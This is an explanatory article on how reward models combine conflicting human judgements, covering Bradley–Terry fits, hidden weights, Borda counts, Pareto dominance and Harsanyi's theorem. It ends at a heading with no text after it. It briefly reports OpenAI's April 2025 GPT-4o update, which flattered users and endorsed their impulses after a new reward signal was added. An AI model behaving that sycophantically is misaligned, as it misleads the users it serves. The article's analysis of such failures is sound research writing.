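# Aggregating conflicting human judgements in reward learning without fixed weights

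## How reward models combine the judgements of many people

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's judgements to estimate a function that scores each possible output of an AI system by how good it is. Developers then train the system to produce high-scoring outputs. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT. The people judging the outputs often disagree, but the function gives each output a single score, so fitting the function also settles their disagreements.

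### From comparisons to a reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a number. Finally, they have the first model, now called the policy, write responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the policy to produce responses that score higher. RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

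Reward models learn from a large number of human choices. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models, which offered two responses at each turn. The worker picked the more helpful response or, in a separate exercise meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The team discarded the comparisons with the weakest stated preference and counted all the others equally.

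Most developers turn such choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model. If response x has reward r(x) and response y has reward r(y), the model puts the chance that an annotator prefers x at

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a chance of 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has a chance of 88%. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. Fitting the model means searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising a total penalty. Each recorded choice adds log(1 + e^(−gap)) to the total, where the gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. This penalty is 0.31 if the chosen response is ahead by 1 and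 1.31 if it is behind by 1.

The last step, training the policy on the reward model, can magnify small gaps in reward. In the ideal outcome, the new policy's probability for a response is proportional to the old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). At β = 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 2.7. At β = 5, it multiplies them by about 148, so a slight preference in the reward model can become a near-certainty in the responses users see.

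### Four kinds of source

A source of judgement is anything that supplies a ranking or score that goes into the reward. The most familiar source is the individual annotator, though it is not obvious what an annotator's verdict represents. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three possibilities. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement, in which case they should choose what the designers would have chosen. They may provide evidence, in which case their expertise matters. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the population.

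The judgements a reward model combines can come from different stakeholder groups, written criteria or types of feedback. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, point out that preferences differ systematically between communities, and that a single reward model reduces them to a "majoritarian compromise". Written criteria, or rubrics, are lists of requirements, such as factual accuracy, that a judge model checks one at a time. For types of feedback, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how the same choice model now covers both revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people give when asked to compare options. The two can differ, even within one person.

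An option is undominated when no other available option does at least as well by every source and better by at least one. What that amounts to depends on the kind of source:

- With annotators, it means that every replacement would meet an objection from someone, and one careless click counts as an objection.
- With stakeholder groups, every replacement would cost some group something it cares about.
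- With criteria, an improvement on one standard has to come at the expense of another, though possibly no person is worse off.
- With stated and revealed preference, the two measurements do not jointly favour any alternative, which may only mean that one of them is a poor measurement.

### Weights that nobody chose

Suppose 80 annotators prefer x to y, 20 prefer y to x, and each labels the pair once. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write the quantity that a reward model fits as the average of the annotators' individual probabilities. Here that average is 80%, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 4, about 1.39, in favour of x. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the two views come from who was recruited, without anyone setting them explicitly. Recruiting another 20 people who prefer y would halve the gap to 0.69.

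Each comparison carries equal weight, so people who label more have more influence. If the original 20 each label the pair four times, the gap vanishes. In practice, a few people can supply most of the labels. When Bai and colleagues vetted their workforce, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. Criteria with more comparisons also get more weight. The main dataset from that project contains 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so pooling it without rebalancing gives helpfulness more than twice the weight of harmlessness.

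Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for information that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which criterion applied. They trained reward models on comparisons from the Anthropic project, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so in 3.7% of cases, but its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 49.5%, no better than chance. The model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of cases, a rate nobody had decided was acceptable, and judged helpfulness with 68.2% accuracy.

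Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for each of these users, who make up 80% of the total, and raises it by 10 for everyone else. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so mentioning the grant is better on average. But the comparisons run 80 to 20 against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ordering by average utility, so collecting more of them would not help.

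There is still a reasonable case for pooling. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies the assumption behind it, that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues support this under restrictive conditions, proving that the pooled fit ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. Slips and inattention may come close to meeting these conditions, but a split by income does not, because the deviations then depend on what the response is about.

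Preprocessing also changes how much each person's judgement counts. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments reduce each pair to its majority label before any fitting, which turns an 80–20 split into 100–0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooled comparisons yield a score that reflects the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function, not a neutral "human preference". The survey adds that direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

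### The Borda count

With two options, pooling people's judgements amounts to counting how many prefer each one. With three or more, it matches the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins. Dividing an option's total by the highest possible total gives the chance that a random voter prefers it to a random alternative.

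Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options exactly as the Borda count does. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can assign any reward to each option. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins against the others add up to its actual wins. An option with a higher reward has better predicted odds against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins and a higher Borda score.

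*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a small example in which five people rank three colours. The last row below adds the Bradley–Terry rewards for the same data, with blue fixed at zero.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue (points each) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three people rank blue, red, green (points each) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Borda total | 7 | 6 | 2 |
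| Fitted reward | 0.31 | 0 | −1.24 |

Red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people rank blue first and blue would beat each rival in a majority vote. The fitted rewards imply that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when the true figure is 40%. They also imply that 82% prefer red to green, when everyone does, and that 78% prefer blue to green, when 60% do. The predictions are correct only for each option's total across its two pairs. Red's predicted shares, 0.58 and 0.82, sum to 1.4, as do its true shares, 0.4 and 1.0.

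All five people rank green below red, so green should not be chosen, but its presence still determines the winner. Without green, blue leads red by a reward gap of 0.41, even though nobody has changed their mind. The set of responses that a developer happens to sample therefore acts as another hidden weight. Halpern and colleagues discuss a version that is likely with language models, where the sample contains many near-copies of one answer and their number shifts the rewards of the rest. The Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If blue's three supporters falsely placed green second, red would drop to 4 points and blue would win with 6.

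Borda is still a defensible rule. Red is nobody's last choice, and Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability over the depth of a narrower majority's support. Many people would want that from a chatbot, though others would find the results bland. The problem is that a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model has chosen broad acceptability, probably without realising it.

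### Explicit weights, implicit weights and no weights

The obvious remedy is to choose the weights openly, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does for medical and scientific questions. It uses a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, then gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of known pitfalls 0.9. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. Anyone can inspect and dispute these weights, which is an advantage over a pooled fit.

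Fixed weights still allow trade-offs that the people who set them might not want. In a rubric with one essential criterion (weight 1.0) and two important ones (0.7 each), a response that misses only the essential criterion scores 1.4/2.4, or 0.58, while a response that meets only the essential criterion scores 0.42. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the term "compensation" for cases like this, where easy criteria make up for a critical failure.

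A criterion's influence depends on more than its stated weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the rise in a judge model's average score when a response really does meet that criterion, and its effective weight as its stated weight times its gain. With the language model Mistral-7B as judge, gains averaged about 22 points with a standard deviation of about 9. Two criteria with equal stated weights, one with a gain a standard deviation below the average and the other a standard deviation above, would differ more than twofold in influence. Rescaling the scores to equalise the gains reduced the share of response groups in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain amplifies the noise in that criterion.

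Gunjal and colleagues also gave a judge model the whole rubric and had it give one overall rating. This produced their best results overall, but the weights are then implicit in the judge model, so nobody can inspect them.

Adding a new source of judgements can reduce the influence of existing ones even when their scores stay the same. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update's changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the clicks, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

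The remaining possibility is to use no weights and rank one option above another only when no source ranks them the other way. Multiplying one source's scores by ten then doesn't change the ranking, and neither does adding a thousand annotators who hold a view already represented. Somebody still has to decide who or what counts as a source. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective defines a collective decision rule, and leaving disputed pairs unranked would be one too.

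The drawback of this rule is that it leaves a pair unranked whether the split is 80–20 or 99–1. A single reward number cannot represent an unranked pair, because any two numbers are either equal or in order. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, a scalar reward presupposes that people can rank every pair. In the colour example, the five voters agree only that red is better than green, which is enough to discard green but not to choose between red and blue. Can a learner train a useful policy using only what its sources agree on?

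## What it means for an option to be undominated

When a learner relies only on agreement among its sources, the number of options it can rule out varies widely with how many sources there are and how closely their rankings match.

### Dominance and the undominated set

Suppose a medical chatbot has written five candidate replies to the same question. A panel of patients, a panel of doctors and a team of safety reviewers each score every reply from 0 to 10.

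| | Patients | Doctors | Safety reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Reply 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Reply 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reply 4 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Reply 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Write s_i(x) for the score that source i gives to option x. Option x dominates option y if

$$s_i(x) \ge s_i(y) \text{ for every source } i, \quad \text{and} \quad s_i(x) > s_i(y) \text{ for at least one.}$$

The undominated set consists of the available options that no other available option dominates. Much of the literature, including *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), calls it the Pareto front. Reply 2 scores higher than Reply 3 with patients and doctors and equals it on safety, so it dominates Reply 3. In each of the other nine pairs, each reply scores higher than the other with at least one source, so neither dominates. The undominated set is therefore Replies 1, 2, 4 and 5.

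A stricter version of dominance requires x to score higher than y with every source. Reply 3 would then be undominated because of its tie on safety, and all five replies would survive. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call options that survive this test "weakly Pareto optimal" in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*. In one of their examples, the test keeps two options scoring (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2), although the second scores no higher than the first on either measure. "Dominates" here always means the ordinary version.

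Discarding dominated options from a finite list is safe because every discarded option has a replacement in the undominated set that no source likes less. We can find this replacement by moving from the discarded option to one that dominates it, then to one that dominates that, and so on. Each move raises at least one score and lowers none, so the chain can't loop, and because the list is finite, it has to end at an undominated option.

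### What the filter uses and what it ignores

The dominance test compares scores only within the same source, so it depends only on how each source ranks the options. Squaring the patients' scores changes 9, 6, 5, 2 and 1 to 81, 36, 25, 4 and 1 but leaves the undominated set unchanged. The set would also stay the same if the doctors switched to letter grades that preserved their ranking, or if a second panel of patients gave the same ranking as the first. Whether one option dominates another does not depend on any third option.

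Adding a source with a different ranking can change which options are undominated. If a fourth group preferred Reply 3 to Reply 2, Reply 3 would return to the undominated set. Unless it breaks an exact tie, a new source can add options to the set but not remove them.

The filter also takes no account of how much better one option is than another. Reply 5 scores lowest with both patients and doctors. Doctors rate it eight points below Reply 4, but it survives because it leads by three points on safety, and a lead of a tenth of a point would have been enough. Any option with the sole highest score from one source is undominated, however low its other scores, so much of the choice is left to the tie-breaking rule.

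### Unranked options are not equal options

Patients prefer Reply 1 to Reply 4, while doctors and safety reviewers prefer Reply 4. Dominance therefore leaves the pair unranked, which is different from ranking them as tied.

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to test whether two options are equal when neither seems better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So neither career is better than the other, and they are not equal.

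The same test works on the replies. If Replies 1 and 4 were equally good, raising Reply 4's safety score from 7 to 8 would have to place it above Reply 1. But patients still prefer Reply 1 by 9 to 2, so dominance still doesn't rank the pair.

Treating unranked pairs as ties can discard information that the sources agree on. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, give the example of three programs run on three tests. One program passes the first two tests, another passes only the third, and the last passes only the first. The program with two passes dominates the one that passes only the first test, and the other two pairs are unranked. If a reward scores the programs in each unranked pair equally, all three programs must get the same score, so the reward no longer shows that one dominates another. Similarly, a reward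 that set Replies 2 and 3 each equal to Reply 1 would lose the ranking between Replies 2 and 3.

Some training data loses the distinction between "equivalent" and "ambiguous" comparisons before learning starts. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, record each comparison as 0, 1 or 0.5 and use 0.5 for both cases, so a learner can't tell from the label which one the annotator meant.

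Also, not every unranked pair is a hard choice. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that two options can both be undominated even when one is plainly preferable, as in the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both can also be undominated when a person is indifferent between them, as a consumer might be between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. The lack of dominance shows only that the sources disagree about the pair.

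Philosophers disagree about whether options can be incomparable in themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that one option is always better or the two are equal, but that we sometimes can't tell which. Others, such as John Broome, attribute apparent incomparability to vagueness in the word "better". Ruth Chang accepts that neither of Raz's careers is better than the other and that they aren't equal, but thinks they may be "on a par", a fourth relation that still allows a reasoned choice. If the problem is ignorance, more judgements might settle how two options compare, but on the other two views they might not. The result for Replies 1 and 4 doesn't depend on which view is right, because it concerns the dominance rule and not the true value of the replies.

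### Options that no weights can select

If every weight is positive, an option that wins under fixed weights is undominated, because any option that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. But an undominated option may not win under any fixed weights. Suppose two sources score three options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another. If the first source has weight w and the second 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The larger of the first two is always at least 5, so (4, 4) never wins. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for problems with several objectives, uses the standard term "unsupported" for such undominated options.

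People can have good reasons to want an undominated option that no set of weights would select. The *Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it gives something to clients with different interests. If the amounts there are small enough, no prices for the two minerals would make it the best choice, so a developer who tried every possible set of weights and looked only at the winners would never see it.

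The scales also affect which options can win under some choice of weights. With the scores in the table, all four undominated replies can win. Reply 2, for example, wins with weights of 0.5 for patients, 0.5 for doctors and 0 for safety, and also with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the patients' scores are squared again, Reply 2 becomes (36, 6, 5), against (81, 2, 4) for Reply 1 and (4, 9, 7) for Reply 4. With safety at zero, the doctors' weight can be at most 10.7 times the patients' for Reply 2 to beat Reply 4, but must be at least 11.3 times the patients' for it to beat Reply 1. Giving safety some weight doesn't help, so Reply 2 can no longer win under any weights, even though every source ranks the replies as before.

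### Lotteries as options

The case for keeping (4, 4) weakens if the system may choose at random. A fair lottery between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has expected scores of (5, 5), so (4, 4) is dominated if lotteries count as available options.

Qiu and colleagues prove that when policies can randomise, every undominated policy is optimal under some set of positive weights. When policies must be deterministic, some undominated policies may not be optimal under any positive weights. A language model that samples its responses already randomises, so the first result applies to it. But the result is a weaker argument for returning to weights than it seems, because weights give poor control over which lottery is chosen. With equal weights, every lottery between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has a weighted sum of 5, and with any other weights one of the two pure options scores highest, so no weights select only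 the fair lottery.

The *Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* concludes that computing the full Pareto front is necessary only when policies must be deterministic and the user's preferences may not be a weighted sum of the objectives. It assumes that whoever chooses a policy reduces its scores to one number, even if only implicitly. Someone who regards the options as incomparable would reject that assumption.

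There are also reasons not to admit lotteries. No user receives the (5, 5), because each gets a reply that one source scores 10 and the other scores 0. The survey notes that choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate. Expected scores also depend on more than how each source ranks the replies. If the patients' scores are squared, a lottery that gives Reply 1 with 42% probability and Reply 4 with 58% has expected scores of about (36.3, 6.1, 5.7) and dominates Reply 2, though no lottery does so on the original scale. A developer who admits lotteries therefore has to defend the scale of each source's scores, which the plain filter does not require.

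### How fast the undominated set grows

Suppose d sources rank the options independently and at random, without ties. For any pair of options, each source after the first has a 50% chance of agreeing with it, so all d sources agree with probability 2^(1−d). That is 50% for two sources, 25% for three and 0.2% for ten.

An option needs only one dominating rival to be discarded, so a long list can shrink a lot even when most pairs are unranked. To find the expected number of survivors E(n, d) among n options, sort the options by the last source's ranking, best first. The option in position k can only be dominated by the k − 1 options above it. All of these beat it on the last source, so it survives exactly when none of them dominates it on the remaining d − 1 sources. In other words, it must be undominated among the first k options with one source fewer. On average E(k, d−1) of those k options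 are, and each is equally likely to be one of them, so the chance is E(k, d−1)/k. Adding up the positions gives

$$E(n,d) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{E(k,d-1)}{k}, \qquad E(n,1) = 1.$$

*A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) uses an equivalent formula for the chance that a given option is undominated. With two sources, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about 5.2 for 100 options.

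| Independent sources | Chance that all agree on a pair | Undominated out of 10 | Undominated out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 25% | 5.1 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 6% | 8.1 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 9.9 | 93.8 |

For five options and three sources the formula gives 3.3, so the four survivors among the chatbot's replies are nothing unusual.

For a fixed number of sources d, the expected number of undominated options among n grows slowly, roughly as (log n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!. Going from 100 options to 10,000 raises it from 5.2 to 9.8 with two sources, and from 14.3 to 48.7 with three. So with few sources, sampling more replies reduces the fraction that survive the filter.

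Filtering out dominated options helps much less when there are many sources. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, put the point where the filter stops working at about 2.885 log n independent sources, where n is the number of options and log is the natural logarithm. At that point the expected number of dominated options is about one, and each further source halves it. The threshold is about 13 sources for 100 options and 27 for 10,000. A developer with 30 independent annotators would have to sample a very large number of replies before the filter removed even a few.

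All these figures assume finely graded scores. Yes-or-no criteria behave differently, because a reply that meets all of them dominates every reply that doesn't. Jacobovic and Zuk show that, as the number of replies grows, the share that is undominated approaches the chance of meeting every criterion. With three independent criteria, each met half the time, that chance is one in eight, and the undominated replies tie because they all meet every criterion. With many criteria, the sample may not contain a reply that meets them all.

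### When sources are not independent

Fewer options are undominated when the sources mostly agree than when they conflict. If all sources rank the options identically, only the top option is undominated, but if two sources rank them in exactly opposite orders, every option is undominated.

The size of the undominated set depends mostly on whether the best options force a trade-off, so overall correlation can be a misleading guide to it. *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* (2018) compares pairs of scores spread evenly over a square with pairs spread evenly over a disc. The correlation is zero in both shapes. But in a disc, an option close to the maximum on one score can't be close to it on the other, and the undominated set grows like √n instead of log n, where n is the number of options. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) studies scores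 whose sum can't exceed a fixed total. With d such scores, the number of options undominated when they arrive and the number undominated at the end both grow like n^(1−1/d). Out of 100 options, about 17 are undominated at the end with two such scores and 46 with three, compared with 5 and 14 when the scores are independent.

Criteria conflict much more often in some datasets than in others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted the response pairs on which criteria disagree in two datasets used to train language models. In HelpSteer, which rates responses on qualities such as correctness and verbosity, three criteria conflicted on 11.9% of pairs and five on 17.9%. If the criteria were independent, those figures would be 75% and 94%. A dominance filter could therefore rule out one response in many HelpSteer pairs. In BeaverTails, where the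 two criteria are helpfulness and harmlessness, they conflicted on 53.8% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected if they were independent.

How often reward models agree also depends on the task. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) used pairs of reward models to score responses from a model trained for neither objective. On summaries, the two reward models ranked responses the same way about half the time, as independent sources would. On dialogue, they systematically disagreed.

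A learner that chooses which pairs to ask about may get a much higher proportion of conflicting pairs than the dataset as a whole contains. The method in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) looks for informative comparisons, and 58% to 80% of those it selected from HelpSteer were conflicting. Such pairs tend to score high for informativeness because the policy can't match every objective's preference on them.

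If too many options survive the filter, a developer can allow some slack. The *Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes keeping a smaller set, chosen so that for every dropped option, some kept option is at most slightly worse on each source. With a slack of three points, keeping Replies 2 and 5 is enough, because Reply 2 is at most three points below Replies 1, 3 and 4 on every score. But using the same slack for every source treats three points from the patients as comparable to three points from the safety reviewers, so the result again depends on the sources' scales, which the filter had avoided.

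## When agreement between sources forces fixed weights

The unanimity condition requires a reward learner's overall ranking to place x above y whenever every source does. Together with standard assumptions about choice under uncertainty, it also forces the learner to use fixed weights to rank pairs on which the sources disagree, even though the condition alone doesn't cover those pairs.

### Harsanyi's theorem

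The economist John Harsanyi discovered this result while looking for a foundation for utilitarianism. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered rankings of lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with given probabilities. In its usual modern form, the theorem has four premises:

- Each source ranks lotteries by expected utility. It assigns a number, a utility, to each outcome and prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average.
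- The overall ranking also follows expected utility, with utilities of its own.
- The sources and the overall ranking all use the same probabilities.
- If every source rates one lottery at least as high as another, so does the overall ranking. If some source also rates it higher, the overall ranking places it higher.

It follows that the overall utility of an option x is a weighted sum,

$$U(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x) + c,$$

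where u_i is source i's utility, the weights w_i are positive constants, and c is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Harsanyi's original version required only that the overall ranking be indifferent whenever every source is. As Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, set out, that weaker condition still yields a weighted sum but allows negative weights.

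With two sources, the proof can be drawn in two dimensions. The diagram uses the patients and doctors from the chatbot example, without the safety reviewers, and treats their scores as utilities. Patients therefore value a coin flip between Reply 1 and Reply 4 at the average of 9 and 2, which is 5.5. Each lottery is a point, with the patients' expected score on the horizontal axis and the doctors' on the vertical. Reply 1 is at (9, 2), Reply 4 is at (2, 9), and the coin flip is halfway between them at (5.5, 5.5).

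If two lotteries occupy the same point, both sources are indifferent between them, so by unanimity the overall ranking must rank them equally. Overall utility therefore depends only on the point. Because the overall ranking follows expected utility, overall utility halfway between two points must be halfway between its values at those points, and the same goes for any other mixture. If we draw overall utility as height above the diagram, it therefore forms a flat, tilted surface, and the points of equal height lie on parallel straight lines whose slope gives the ratio of the two weights. Moving right or up raises one source's utility without lowering the other's, so the surface must rise in both directions, which makes both weights positive.

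A single judgement that two replies are equal then fixes the ratio of the weights, and so the rest of the ranking. Suppose the overall ranking places Replies 1 and 4 level. Seven patient points must then count for as much as seven doctor points, so the weights are equal, and Reply 2, with a total of 12, ranks above the other two, which each total 11. If the overall ranking instead places Replies 1 and 2 level, three patient points count for as much as four doctor points. The patient and doctor weights are then in the ratio 4 to 3, and Reply 4 ranks below the other two, with a weighted total of 35 against their 42.

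The theorem shows that a learner meeting all four premises behaves as if it had fixed weights, whether or not anyone chose them. It doesn't determine which weights a developer should use. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that the unit of each utility scale is arbitrary, so doubling a source's utilities and halving its weight changes nothing. They also mention what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that the utilities may not measure anyone's well-being.

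### Which premise to give up

A learner without fixed weights must therefore reject at least one premise. Some critics object to applying unanimity to lotteries, and an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof shows why. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, but neither likes coconuts. In the first lottery, a coin flip decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the second, the flip decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of getting a fruit they like in either lottery, so by unanimity the two lotteries are equally good. Someone who cares about equality may still prefer the first, because Ann and Bob always fare alike. They can hold that view by applying unanimity only to final outcomes.

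Others reject independence, one of the axioms behind expected utility. It requires that if one lottery is better than another, it remains better when we mix both with the same chance of something else. If Replies 1 and 4 are equally good overall, then under expected utility a coin flip between them is no better than either. But the flip gives patients and doctors an equal chance of getting the reply they prefer, so some people would call it fairer.

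These objections remove the argument for a weighted sum, but a developer who accepted them could still rank every reply, for instance by its lowest score. Leaving some pairs unranked means giving up completeness, the axiom that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.

### The case against completeness

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't use objectives that rank every pair of outcomes. One example is software that allocates doctors' time and has to trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility across many people. The argument starts from theorems in ethics showing that a few plausible conditions contradict each other.

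One of them, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns populations of different sizes. Its conditions lead to a circle of four populations:

- Population A is a group of people who all have very good lives.
- Population B contains the same people, now even happier, plus a very large number of others whose lives are barely worth living. Adding worthwhile lives while making everyone else happier shouldn't make things worse, so B is at least as good as A.
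- Population C is the same size as B, but everyone has the same low level of welfare, slightly above that of the people added in B. If there are enough of those people, a concern for equality makes C at least as good as B.
- Population D is like C, but everyone is slightly better off, so D is better than C.

The last condition is that some population with very good lives, say A, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, including D. So D is better than C, C is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as D, which means no transitive ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

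Eckersley proves that breaking the circle requires leaving at least two comparisons unranked. If we leave only A and D unranked, the other three comparisons still imply that D is better than A, which the last condition forbids. Leaving two comparisons unranked splits the circle into two separate chains and removes the contradiction. In this example, half the conditions then hold only in the weak sense that the ranking never contradicts them.

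Eckersley has a similar result for learners that assign a probability to each comparison. Every complete ranking must violate at least one of the n conditions in the circle, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. At least one condition is therefore violated with probability 1/n or more, which is at least 25% for the four conditions here.

Learning from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem. People who hold all four intuitions will express them in their pairwise choices, and any single reward number fitted to those choices has to violate at least one intuition. Eckersley also argues that developers misread annotators who can't choose. Existing methods treat such an answer either as no information or as a sign that the options are about equally good, but the annotator may be torn between objectives that don't trade off.

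The theorem shows how much a ranking must leave open to avoid contradicting any of the conditions, but not that leaving comparisons open is better than dropping a condition. A weighted sum of the sources' scores is consistent, and some philosophers accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small happy one. Eckersley replies that people disagree so widely about which condition to drop that a developer would be irresponsible to pick one. That seems right for a hospital system, but less compelling for a chatbot's choice of tone, where a rough compromise does little harm.

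### Hard choices

Wang argues that completeness can fail even when people agree. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Even with good estimates of what he could contribute and how much his mother would suffer, he finds neither option better, and a slightly larger contribution to the war wouldn't settle the matter. Wang calls this a hard choice and distinguishes it from uncertainty. A group of ethicists could agree about every relevant value, be certain of their view, and still hold that no exact set of weights is correct. An AI agent with exact weights would then be misaligned with all of them.

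This is a stronger claim than Eckersley needs. If unranked pairs come from uncertainty about the right ranking, more evidence should reduce their number, but if Wang is right, some would remain. Incomparability also makes training data ambiguous. When someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, they may prefer Lisbon, they may have picked arbitrarily between incomparable options, or they may have come to prefer it by rethinking their priorities. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases, so a reward model can't learn the difference from it. An "incomparable" button would help only if annotators could reliably distinguish incomparability from indifference and from not knowing, and Wang doubts they can.

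Wang also argues that we would distrust a person who found the student's choice easy, and may distrust an AI agent for the same reason. This argument is less persuasive because, as Wang acknowledges, people already rely on software that never recognises a hard choice. Recognising hard choices can also be dangerous, as it would be if a self-driving car handed every one back to its driver.

Even an agent that could identify hard choices might not be able to resolve them as people do. On Wang's account, resolving a hard choice means forming a preference by reconsidering one's own objectives, rather than picking arbitrarily. Wang argues that existing AI agents can't do this as autonomously as people can, and leaves open whether developers should want them to, since an agent that revises its own objectives is harder to control.

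Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rationality requires maximizing expected utility, but they would align AI systems with norms suited to each system's role, such as the norms of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these norms. Wang replies that such norms can also conflict and produce hard choices.

### A set of weights in place of one

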